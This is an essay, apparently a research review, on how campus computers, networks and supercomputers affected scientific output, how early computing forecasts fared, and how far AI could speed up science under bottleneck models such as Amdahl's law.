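Apon and colleagues' 2010 study followed universities over time, which controls for permanent differences between them. Each additional appearance on the Top 500 list of supercomputers was associated with about 60 more papers that year, 13 more the next year and 63 fewer the year after, a net gain of only about 10. They suggest that the benefits of a machine fade quickly unless the university keeps investing. But the first-year increase seems too fast to be due to the machine, since researchers have to run their calculations, write up the results and get them through review. A university may instead have bought its machine when its research was already going well.

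*Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (Smith, Gemmill and colleagues, 2025) used records from five large research universities to model their output the way economists model a factory's, with computing power as capital and the pay of computing staff as labor. An extra 100 teraflops was associated with about 20 more papers a year, and an extra $100,000 in staff pay with about 137 more.

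The second figure probably reflects growth in pay, computing power and publications over the same years, which the model does not account for separately. Taken literally, it would mean that a university could get another paper for $730. The estimates for individual universities range from 15 to 134 papers per $100,000. Even so, staff pay tracked publications more closely than computing power did, as economists would expect if it takes skilled people to make supercomputers useful.

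### How busy machines created a natural experiment

Boudou and McKeon have the best evidence on supercomputers, because the researchers they studied did not fully control how much computing time they received. XSEDE, an NSF-funded program, gave American researchers free computing time on a national network of supercomputers. Every three months, a committee of about 60 scientists read the applications and recommended the amount of time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff used a formula to cut the recommended amounts.

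Suppose two chemistry projects each need a million hours, and the machines have 90 million hours available each quarter. The first project applies when recommendations total 100 million hours, and the second when they total 120 million. If the formula cut every project by the same percentage, the first would get 90 percent of what it needed and the second 75 percent. The difference depends only on what other people asked for, so it is close to random from the chemists' point of view.

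The real formula cut larger recommendations more and favored projects with NSF funding. Boudou and McKeon therefore adjusted for the size of the recommendation, NSF funding, field and the year a project began. They also checked that the share granted was unrelated to a researcher's seniority, institution, earlier papers or earlier citations.

A project that received 10 percentage points more of its recommended time produced about 15 percent more papers, or about one more for the average project, which had 6.4. Going from 80 to 90 percent of the recommended time means 12.5 percent more computing, so the number of papers grew slightly faster than computing time. Weather forecasters gained far less from additional computing, but making every forecast more accurate is much harder than writing another paper.

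The effect on total output may be smaller, because Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers reported to it. A scientist who received too little computing time might have finished a paper on another machine and never mentioned XSEDE. But Boudou and McKeon argue that few alternatives existed for such large calculations, and researchers they interviewed said their university machines were too small.

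More computing time also changed what people studied. With 10 points more, projects covered topics that other XSEDE researchers had studied about 5 percent less, and the average paper covered about 5 percent more concepts. Boudou and McKeon report that each project's newest topics became newer and that its least-cited paper received fewer citations. Those two findings are weaker, because a project with more papers tends to have more extreme ones by chance. The average number of citations per paper did not change significantly.

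### Why the gains cannot simply be added

The estimated gains of 15 percent from a first campus computer, 17 percent from BITNET and 15 percent from more supercomputer time should not be multiplied into a combined gain of 55 percent, because they describe different groups. The first estimate compares calculation-heavy physical sciences with other physical sciences, the second applies to life scientists at middle-ranked universities, and the third applies to people who already used supercomputers. The technologies also did different jobs. BITNET helped people find partners and exchange files, but did not make simulations faster.

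Some gains probably came from other universities. In the 2010 study, an additional Top 500 appearance was associated with $2.4 million more in NSF funding that year. A university's computer purchase does not increase the NSF's budget, so most of that money would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Similarly, a productive chemist who moves to a university with a better computer raises that university's output without adding to total output worldwide.

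XSEDE's computing time was also limited, so giving one project more hours left fewer for others. But with more machines, the program could have cut each project's time less. Boudou and McKeon's estimate is a reasonable guide to what that would have achieved, at least for projects like those they studied.

### Returns on national supercomputers

*The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) estimates the financial return on ARCHER2, the British national supercomputer hosted by the University of Edinburgh. Its central estimate is £8.30 for every £1 of public money, with a 90 percent range from £4.60 to £24.10. The consultancy London Economics carried out the evaluation for one of the machine's funders, and the university announced the result in *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*.

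About 87 percent of the estimated benefit comes from spillovers, meaning gains to companies and the wider economy from academic research. According to the evaluation, these are inherently difficult to value. It also gives a figure that leaves out spillovers and values the research itself only through savings on computing and some extra citations. The last row of the table is calculated from the evaluation's numbers.

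| Benefits counted | Costs counted | Benefits (£ million) | Costs (£ million) | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Machine and research grants | 4,266 | 512 | £8.30 |
| Without research spillovers | Machine only | 517 | 100 | £5.20 |
| Without research spillovers | Machine and research grants | 517 | 512 | £1.00 |

The last row understates the return, since it includes the cost of the research but leaves out most of its value, though it shows how much the result depends on the spillovers. The £8.30 is also the return on a whole research program, and grants make up four-fifths of its cost. To credit that return to the computer, we would need to know what the same grants would have produced without one.

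Comparing the new machine with its predecessor, ARCHER, better reflects the decision the government faced. Herr estimates that keeping ARCHER would have returned £6.70 per £1, and that each extra pound spent on the new machine returned £9.50. Most of that extra benefit again comes from spillovers, and ARCHER might not have lasted without costly repairs.

### Gaps between universities

Networks narrowed the gap between the top universities and those just below them, at least in the number of papers. Lower-ranked universities gained less, partly because many joined late or not at all. Nearly all the top 25 institutions in Ding and colleagues' sample had BITNET within about five years, but only half of those outside the top 50 had it by 1990. The top universities pulled ahead in journal quality, however. *Communication costs in science* (2024) found that citations per paper rose by more than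 10 percent after a university connected to NSFNET, the NSF's own network, mostly because of gains at top and middle-ranked institutions.

Supercomputers on campus are more likely to widen gaps between universities. A reasonably well-equipped one cost about $1 million in 2014, and a university has to replace it every three to five years. Apon and colleagues estimate that running one, including staff, power and buildings, can cost as much as a small or medium-sized academic department. National programs such as XSEDE partly make up for this by giving computing time to researchers whose universities can't afford a large machine. Applicants still have to test their programs and justify in detail how much time they need, which is easier with experienced computing staff nearby.

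## Did early forecasts get the effects right?

The ten forecasts in the table come from six people close to the first computers, who made them long before economists could measure the gains. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, published *As We May Think* in July 1945. Howard Aiken designed the Harvard Mark I. John von Neumann wrote a page for an IBM seminar in December 1949, which Ptak (2011) reprinted in *History of the Future John von Neumann's Crystal Ball the Computer 1949*. He also wrote an essay for *Fortune* in June 1955, *Can We Survive Technology?* The artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made their forecasts in a November 1957 speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out his in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960).

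| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Bush | Researchers will search and link the scientific record at a desk | None | Right about the use, wrong about the machine |
| Late 1940s | Aiken | There is work for only one or two computers | None | Wrong as usually quoted |
| 1949 | Von Neumann | Faster machines will not run out of work | A year or two to adjust | Right |
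| 1949 | Von Neumann | Turbulence, shock waves and quantum mechanics will need fast machines | None | Right, though turbulence remains too costly to simulate fully |
| 1955 | Von Neumann | People will deliberately alter weather and climate on a vast scale | A few decades | Wrong |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will discover and prove an important theorem | 1967 | At least 29 years late |
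| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories will be programs or descriptions of programs | 1967 | Wrong |
| 1960 | Licklider | A network will link computerized libraries to individual users | 1970–75 | Network on time, libraries about 20 years late |
| 1960 | Licklider | Computers will not store all scientific papers in full | None | Wrong |

### Distorted quotations

Some of the best-known forecasts are unreliable as quotations. Aldighieri and Malpassi quote Aiken as saying that there would never be enough work for more than one or two computers. Other versions give six machines, or a dozen for the whole world. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that Aiken once said one or two would be enough, but Aiken was talking about one special kind of use. According to Wikiquote's *Howard H. Aiken*, by 1952 he was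 saying that people had "originally" thought half a dozen large computers would serve the whole country.

A similar remark, that the world needed only about five computers, is attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson and dated to 1943. It may come from a stockholders' meeting in April 1953, where IBM said it had taken plans for a new machine, the 701, to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18.

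Aldighieri and Malpassi also quote von Neumann as saying in 1949 that computing seemed to have reached its limits, though such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in five years". They cite no publication for the remark, and it does not fit what he wrote that December.

### Why faster machines did not run out of work

At the IBM seminar, von Neumann responded to a common worry that very fast computers would finish their work sooner than people could prepare more. He said that scientists had chosen problems to suit the machines they had. He expected them to choose larger problems for faster machines, until it again took somewhat longer to solve a problem than to plan and code it.

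Suppose a simulation of moving air takes 40 hours to program and 60 hours to run. On a machine 100 times faster, it runs in 36 minutes, and the computer then sits idle while people write the next program. Making the cells about 3.2 times finer in each direction, with correspondingly shorter time steps, takes 100 times the arithmetic and brings the run back to 60 hours. Von Neumann expected people to take a year or two to adjust to a faster machine by moving to larger calculations like this. He also foresaw that they would run small problems on the fast machine because nobody would build a slower one for them.

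Computer experts were right that demand for computing would grow quickly. In early 1966 Edward Feigenbaum, who directed Stanford's computation center, wrote in *The Support of Computer Use in Higher Education* that experts had been warning for years that demand doubled about every two years, and that the doubling time had recently fallen to about 16 months. At that rate, demand grows eightfold in four years instead of fourfold. A quarter of Stanford's students and faculty were using computers.

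The National Research Council's *Digital computer needs in universities and colleges* (1966) and the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Computers in higher education* (1967) were official attempts to plan for this growth. Estimates of need are harder to judge than forecasts of use, because need depends on what a university is meant to do with its computers. Demand also depended on who paid. Feigenbaum complained that federal accounting rules required Stanford to pay the full rate for students' computer time, so its computer stood idle on Sunday afternoons when students wanted to use it.

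Von Neumann's list of suitable problems has held up too. He named turbulence, shock waves, flows with chemical or nuclear reactions, and quantum mechanics with two or more particles, and said that Monte Carlo methods would need fast machines. A year earlier, in *The design of a practical high-speed computing machine. The EDSAC*, Maurice Wilkes had predicted a "far-reaching effect on certain fields of scientific research". Like von Neumann, he had in mind problems that scientists already faced, such as equations they could write down but not solve.

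Neither of them said how soon other users would benefit. Vahrenkamp (2018) argues that the American aircraft industry owed its advances more to analog computers than to digital ones. Boeing did not start using computational fluid dynamics until about the mid-1970s, 25 years after von Neumann's list.

### Controlling the weather

Von Neumann's worst forecast was about controlling the weather. In October 1945 Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the electronics company RCA, wrote an *Outline of Weather Proposal*, and on January 9, 1946, he and von Neumann presented a plan to the US Weather Bureau. According to the Weather Guys' *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021), they wanted to use von Neumann's planned computer to control the weather as well as forecast it. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* describes a meeting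 that von Neumann called in Princeton at about the same time, where scientists agreed that weather control might be possible. They thought it could matter in the next war, perhaps by causing a drought to ruin Soviet harvests.

In his 1955 essay, von Neumann reasoned that people could change how much sunlight the Earth keeps, though not how much reaches it. A very thin layer of dark material spread on polar ice would absorb sunlight and melt the ice, and he thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system. He saw that the main difficulty was predicting the effects, but believed that knowledge of the atmosphere was "rapidly approaching" the necessary level. American computer forecasts did not clearly improve on earlier methods until 1958.

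Most of the research went into cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground generators release particles meant to make raindrops form. By the early 1970s, the US government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification. Its field trials never gave convincing results, and it cut the budget sharply between 1972 and 1975. A secret attempt to flood North Vietnamese supply routes also failed. In a 1976 international convention, countries renounced hostile uses of weather modification.

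The sensitivity to small changes that Lorenz found in 1961 helps explain the failure, because nobody can predict what a small push will do to the weather. It is also hard to know afterwards whether a push worked, since the rain might have fallen anyway.

Around 1970, fear of Soviet climate schemes led the US Defense Department to pay for work on a computer model that turned out to have no obvious military use but later helped researchers study global warming. Von Neumann also mentioned in his essay that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and people did go on to change the climate on a vast scale, though unintentionally.

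### Chess, theorems and psychology

Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones, which need judgment. They said computers had so far dealt almost entirely with the first kind, but that programs using rules of thumb would soon handle the second. Their evidence included their own program for finding proofs and another that could tell an O from an A. They admitted successful examples were "still very few".

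Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions. The table omits one of them, that critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power added 242 rating points, which suggests why chess took so long. A program that started at 1,000 points, a beginner's level, and needed 2,700 to challenge a champion would require about seven tenfold increases. That would take about 46 years if computing costs halved every two years, and ten years would add only about 360 points. The calculation is rough, since programs also improved and IBM spent heavily, but it is much closer to the actual 40 years than Simon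 and Newell's ten-year forecast.

When the forecast about theorems came true depends on what counts as discovery. In 1960, by Licklider's account, the best geometry program worked at about the pace of high school students in Brooklyn and made similar mistakes. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases needed to prove that four colors are enough for any map, but two mathematicians had worked out the proof's strategy. The proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, is a stronger candidate. A program called EQP found it in 1996, 29 years after the forecast's deadline. Some mathematicians might not consider that result important, which would make the date even later.

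The psychology forecast was that most theories would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs. Quotations often leave out the ending. Conversable Economist's version stops at "or of qualitative statements", which makes the forecast hard to get wrong. Psychologists did borrow ideas from computing, but most of their theories in 1967 were neither programs nor descriptions of programs.

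Other experts objected at the time. In a letter about the speech, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, the mathematician Richard Bellman sarcastically advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summarized his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". A chess expert whose memoir appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled laughing at the chess prediction because he knew too much about the game. He wrote this long afterwards and got the year of the speech wrong, so his account is only weak evidence that chess players were better judges than programmers.

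### Libraries and networks

The people who built computers for calculation wrote little about using them to store documents or exchange messages. Bush came to the subject because he worried that scientists were publishing more than anyone could find or use, and he pointed out that Mendel's work on heredity had been lost for a generation. He proposed the memex, a desk that would store a person's books and papers on microfilm and let the owner link one item to another. Links between documents became an everyday tool in the 1990s, with computers and the World Wide Web.

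Licklider began by recording how he spent his own working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common scale, then saw the answer within seconds. If a computer had taken over all his preparation, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking. But he studied only himself, and computers also brought new kinds of preparation, such as writing software.

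Licklider envisioned a network of "thinking centers" that would combine libraries and computing within 10 or 15 years. The first links of the ARPANET, which the Defense Department funded, opened in 1969, but scientists could not read most new journals online until the 1990s or later. Licklider underestimated how cheap storage would become. He wrote that storing even a good part of one technical literature would take billions of bits and, "unless things change markedly", cost billions of dollars. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and the stored data from the Large Hadron Collider amount to about eight billion times that.

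### The short run and the long run

A common saying, usually credited to the forecaster Roy Amara, is that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It fits at most five of the ten forecasts. Simon and Newell's three forecasts, which had ten-year deadlines, were too optimistic. Licklider's forecast about storage and Aiken's forecast, as usually quoted, were too pessimistic about a more distant future. Four of the other five were roughly right.

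Some early forecasts contradict the saying that people overestimate short-term change and underestimate long-term change. Von Neumann allowed several decades for weather control and was still far too optimistic. An Air Force study group cited by Licklider was also too optimistic in expecting machines to do much military problem-solving on their own by 1980. Some short-term forecasts were too low. IBM expected five orders for a computer and received 18, and demand for computing grew faster than the experts' rule of thumb predicted.

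The kind of task explains these errors better than how far ahead the forecasters looked. Forecasters tended to underestimate how much people would use computers for things the machines could already do, such as arithmetic and storing text. They overestimated how soon computers would do things nobody yet knew how to make them do well. However, this pattern is drawn from the same few forecasts it explains, and three of the ten come from a single speech.

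The surviving forecasts are also a biased sample. People repeat Aiken's remark because it sounds foolish, and seldom quote von Neumann's accurate page from 1949. As Bellman's joke suggests, people also judge overoptimistic forecasts more kindly. Such a forecast can look farsighted if it comes true decades late, as the chess forecast did, while a prediction that something will never happen looks foolish as soon as it happens.

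## Does the precedent carry over to AI?

Forecasts of what AI will do for science vary as widely as the early forecasts about computers. In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That year the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise the economy's productivity by at most 0.55 percent over ten years.

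Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote both forecasts and explain that they concern different things. Acemoglu left out any effect of AI on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. His small estimate therefore does not measure how much AI would help scientists if he were wrong about that. Amodei's forecast is about science, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that heads of AI companies may be too optimistic and that bold forecasts help them raise money. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) accepts the direction of such forecasts but is cautious about their size.

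Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help scientists search huge numbers of possible ideas and designs, but they assume human judgment will remain necessary for about ten years, especially where data are scarce. Aldighieri and Malpassi infer from early computers that the fields that gain most will be those whose main obstacle AI happens to remove, rather than those that adapt fastest.

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may hold science back by producing more papers. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures of progress stayed flat or fell. In 1970, for example, 90 percent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with 50 percent in 2015, though prize committees may instead have become slower to recognize good work. Narayanan and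 Kapoor suggest that scientists can read only so many papers, so a large increase in new ones pushes their attention toward work that is already famous. They compare speeding up publication to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Much of this disagreement is about how far the slowest steps hold back the rest. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model in which AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A simple version is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction *p* of research time becomes *s* times faster, then

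overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast. That half now takes 5 days instead of 50, so the project takes 55 days and runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other 50 days would remain, so the project could never run more than twice as fast.

| Share of research time affected | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | Upper limit |
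|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

By this formula, Amodei's tenfold speedup would require AI to affect at least 90 percent of biologists' research time, including the time they spend on experiments.

Jones's full model replaces the fixed formula with an adjustable kind of average:

*R* = (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

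Here *r* is the output at each task, *R* is the overall result and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, *R* is an ordinary average, and excellent work at one task makes up for poor work at another. If θ is −1, *R* is the harmonic mean, which gives Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one rises to 100, the ordinary average rises to 50.5 but the harmonic mean only to 1.98. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a typical θ of about −1. Those estimates come from differences between people on research teams, so they may not hold for machines.

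In the full model, a laboratory can also move money between tasks. If half of its spending initially goes on tasks that AI makes ten times more productive, and θ is −1, the laboratory works 2.3 times faster instead of 1.8. The maximum speedup rises from two times to four, because removing half of the work doubles the pace and spending the whole budget on the other half doubles it again. Moving money helps only where more spending speeds up the work, so it would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

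In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones considers a field where machines account for a third of spending and assumes AI is infinitely good at the tasks it does. Research would go at most four times faster if AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and at most 225 times faster if it took over 90 percent.

Early computers offer a rough check on Amdahl's law. After universities installed them, the number of papers in the subfields that had relied most on hand calculation rose by about 31 percent. If computers reduced calculation to almost no time, the law implies that it had taken up 24 percent of research time. This is plausible, although some of the extra papers probably came from additional researchers.

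However, the formula starts from how scientists spend their time now, so it leaves out work that nobody attempts because it would take too long. Kendrew's 1959 map of myoglobin would have taken a person about 2,500 years, and nobody could have predicted it from a record of how crystallographers spent their days in 1940.

Agrawal and colleagues use a more optimistic formula, which multiplies the productivity of four stages of research (finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them). A tenfold improvement in one stage therefore makes research as a whole ten times as productive. Multiplying makes sense where better work at one stage saves work at the next. If chemists find one useful molecule in every 100 they test, and AI raises that to one in ten, they need a tenth as many tests for each success, even though each test takes as long as before.

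### How AI differs from early computers

Early computers did arithmetic, while current AI also reads papers, suggests ideas and writes programs. AI can therefore affect a larger share of research, which favors faster progress. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that machines can now do each part of science and that the remaining problem is to combine them. He helped build Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in the laboratory. But King thinks people are still better at practical laboratory work and at telling which questions are important rather than just easy to answer.

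Scientists can also use AI through computers and networks they already have, while a university that wanted a UNIVAC I in 1951 had to find $1.5 million. This should make adoption faster, but scientists have been slow to use the latest models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines the use of foundation models, which are large AI models that people can reuse for many tasks. The share of publications that used one rose from 0.06 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2024, when it was 38 percent in linguistics and 19 percent in computer science. In most fields, the models were three to six years old when the papers came out.

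Adoption looks higher if older kinds of AI count too. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) searched the abstracts of 227 million works for AI methods. Among works from 2024 that reported any method, 10.7 percent used AI in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4 percent in the life sciences, 3.8 percent in the health sciences and 2.8 percent in the social sciences and humanities. By comparison, ten years after a university got its first computer, about a tenth of its papers mentioned computers. Both AI studies stop in 2024 and miss scientists who used a chatbot to write a program but didn't mention it, so they don't reliably measure how many scientists use AI now.

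The most demanding work is still expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI incur as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. At that rate, one person's computing would cost $8.4 million a year, more than half the price of a UNIVAC I in 2025 dollars. The median researcher there uses about a tenth as much.

Computing power is also concentrated in a few places. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) reports that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China about 15 percent. Papers that used both AI and supercomputers had a 16 percent chance of introducing a term that later papers took up, compared with about 5 percent for papers that used neither. This may be because better laboratories adopted both sooner.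 But if the combination does help, unequal access will slow progress in places with less computing power, as it did when scientists had to travel to use another university's computer.

Another difference is that AI learns from examples, while a simulation needs equations. Scientists can therefore use AI in subjects such as much of biology, where they had few equations to solve. But somebody has to collect the examples, and AlphaFold depended on decades of measured protein structures. So AI speeds up progress where large archives exist and changes little elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor add that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe predicted the planets' positions very well by adding small circles to their paths, and they would not have learned from more data that the Sun was a better choice of center.

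Errors in AI are harder to trace than errors in simulations, which slows research. A programmer can compare a simulation's code with its equations line by line, although nobody may do so for years, as happened with Chang's swapped columns. A trained model has no line of code for each thing it has learned. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before chatbots. They also cite a review which found that none of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI had produced a clinically useful tool. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that journals retract AI papers more often than other papers, except in some of the physical sciences and engineering, including computer science.

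Unlike early computers, AI can also write its own software. The nuclear weapons laboratories spent most of their simulation budget on people, and chemists waited years for programs that applied the theory of molecules. Although AI-written research code contains errors, it should shorten such delays. AI's ability to write software also weakens the comparison with electric motors, whose benefits took decades to arrive mainly because people had to rebuild factories around them.

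The last difference could matter most. Computers replaced the people who did arithmetic and measured film, but scientists kept their jobs and found more to do. If AI replaces scientists as well, it removes the human tasks that set the limit in Jones's model. With θ at −1, he calculates that AI would have to take over about half of those tasks before a tenfold speedup became possible. The history of computing is little guide beyond that point, because no computer before AI did most of a scientist's work.

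### AI compared with older methods

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how well AI performs scientific calculations. It collects 2,507 comparisons between AI and other methods on the same task and data, drawn from 268 papers in 27 disciplines. The table separates cases where AI replaced traditional statistics from those where it replaced scientific computing, which mostly means numerical simulation.

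| Result of using AI | Replacing statistics | Replacing scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

Where the papers gave figures, AI needed about ten times as much computing as statistics on average, but about 1/600 as much as simulation. Using less computing sometimes reduced accuracy. One program estimated the properties of gravitational waves about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but the average error rose from 18 to 22 percent.

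AI has improved against simulation in particular. It performed better and used fewer resources in 22 percent of the comparisons from before 2012 and in 50 percent of those from 2020 to 2024. AI was most successful in the earth and space sciences, which include weather forecasting, where learned models now outperform physics models at most tasks. It did better on both measures in 38 percent of all comparisons in this group, against 22 percent in physical modeling, although it replaced nearly the same mix of methods in both. AI's success evidently depends on the problem as well as the method it replaces.

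These results probably overstate AI's performance somewhat because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, papers often compare AI with unsuitable older methods. But the comparisons end in early 2025, so they leave out the newest models. They also measure only how well AI does tasks that people have already set, and a faster simulation speeds up research only where scientists were waiting for simulations to finish.

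### Mathematics without experiments

Mathematics comes closest to having no other bottleneck, since a proof needs no laboratory, patients or telescope. Progress there has been extremely fast. In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that mathematicians were doing in a day what would once have taken weeks or months, but that no single result was yet a major breakthrough.

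In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, according to Fortune (2026). In July, mathematicians confirmed overnight that an Anthropic model had settled another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the result best known to computer scientists, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, even a slightly better approximate answer is extremely hard to compute.

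In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The evening before Aaronson heard the news, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the 1970s. Aaronson calls it a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

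Latent demand would produce this pattern. Mathematicians had a long list of precisely stated problems, and a computer could check many of the answers. A solved conjecture is also better evidence of progress than a count of papers, because mathematicians had decided the problem mattered long before AI solved it.

But people now have to understand the proofs, and the day after OpenAI's October release, almost nobody understood any of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, could not read its proof without help from AI. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the results, though he expected some once mathematicians had absorbed the new ideas. If people have to absorb them without AI, their reading speed will limit how quickly the results become useful, but it may not if AI can apply its own ideas.

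### AI research by AI

AI research needs experiments, but they run on computers, so AI can carry them out as well as plan them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

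Even if those tasks were typical of all research at OpenAI, and the agents' 46 percent share took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only about 1.9. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the agents' share of all the work is probably lower than 46 percent.

### Rough timescales by field

The table applies Amdahl's law to four types of field, assuming that AI makes the affected work ten times faster. The shares of research time are assumptions, since nobody has measured them well. The last column gives the number of years between the first AI model good enough for the job and a clear effect on the field's results.

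| Type of field | Share of research time affected | Overall speedup | Years to a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and other work based on proofs | 90–99% | 5–9 times | 1–2 |
| Research done mostly on computers with existing data | 50–80% | 1.8–3.6 times | 3–6 |
| Laboratory science | 30–50% | 1.4–1.8 times | 5–10 |
| Drug development | 10–30% | 1.1–1.4 times | 13–16 |

The estimate for mathematics is the time between the 2025 Olympiad and the proofs of late 2026. It is short partly because AI companies ran the models themselves instead of waiting for mathematicians to adopt them. The estimate for computer-based research, three to six years, is the usual age of the models in Trišović and colleagues' papers, which already includes the time needed to do and publish the work. The estimate for laboratory science adds two to four years for experiments. The estimate for drugs adds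 ten years, the average time needed to design one according to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

The waiting times would shrink if AI agents learned to find and use new models on their own. Robots that run experiments day and night would increase the share of laboratory work that AI can affect. Errors would reduce these gains, because scientists would use the time they had saved to check for them.

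The table's speedup for laboratory science is far below the tenfold gain Amodei expects in biology. He could still be right if AI mainly reduces the number of experiments biologists need, as in the example of the chemists' molecules. An early sign would be a sharp fall in the share of candidate drugs that fail in trials, which would save years of work even if each trial took as long as before.
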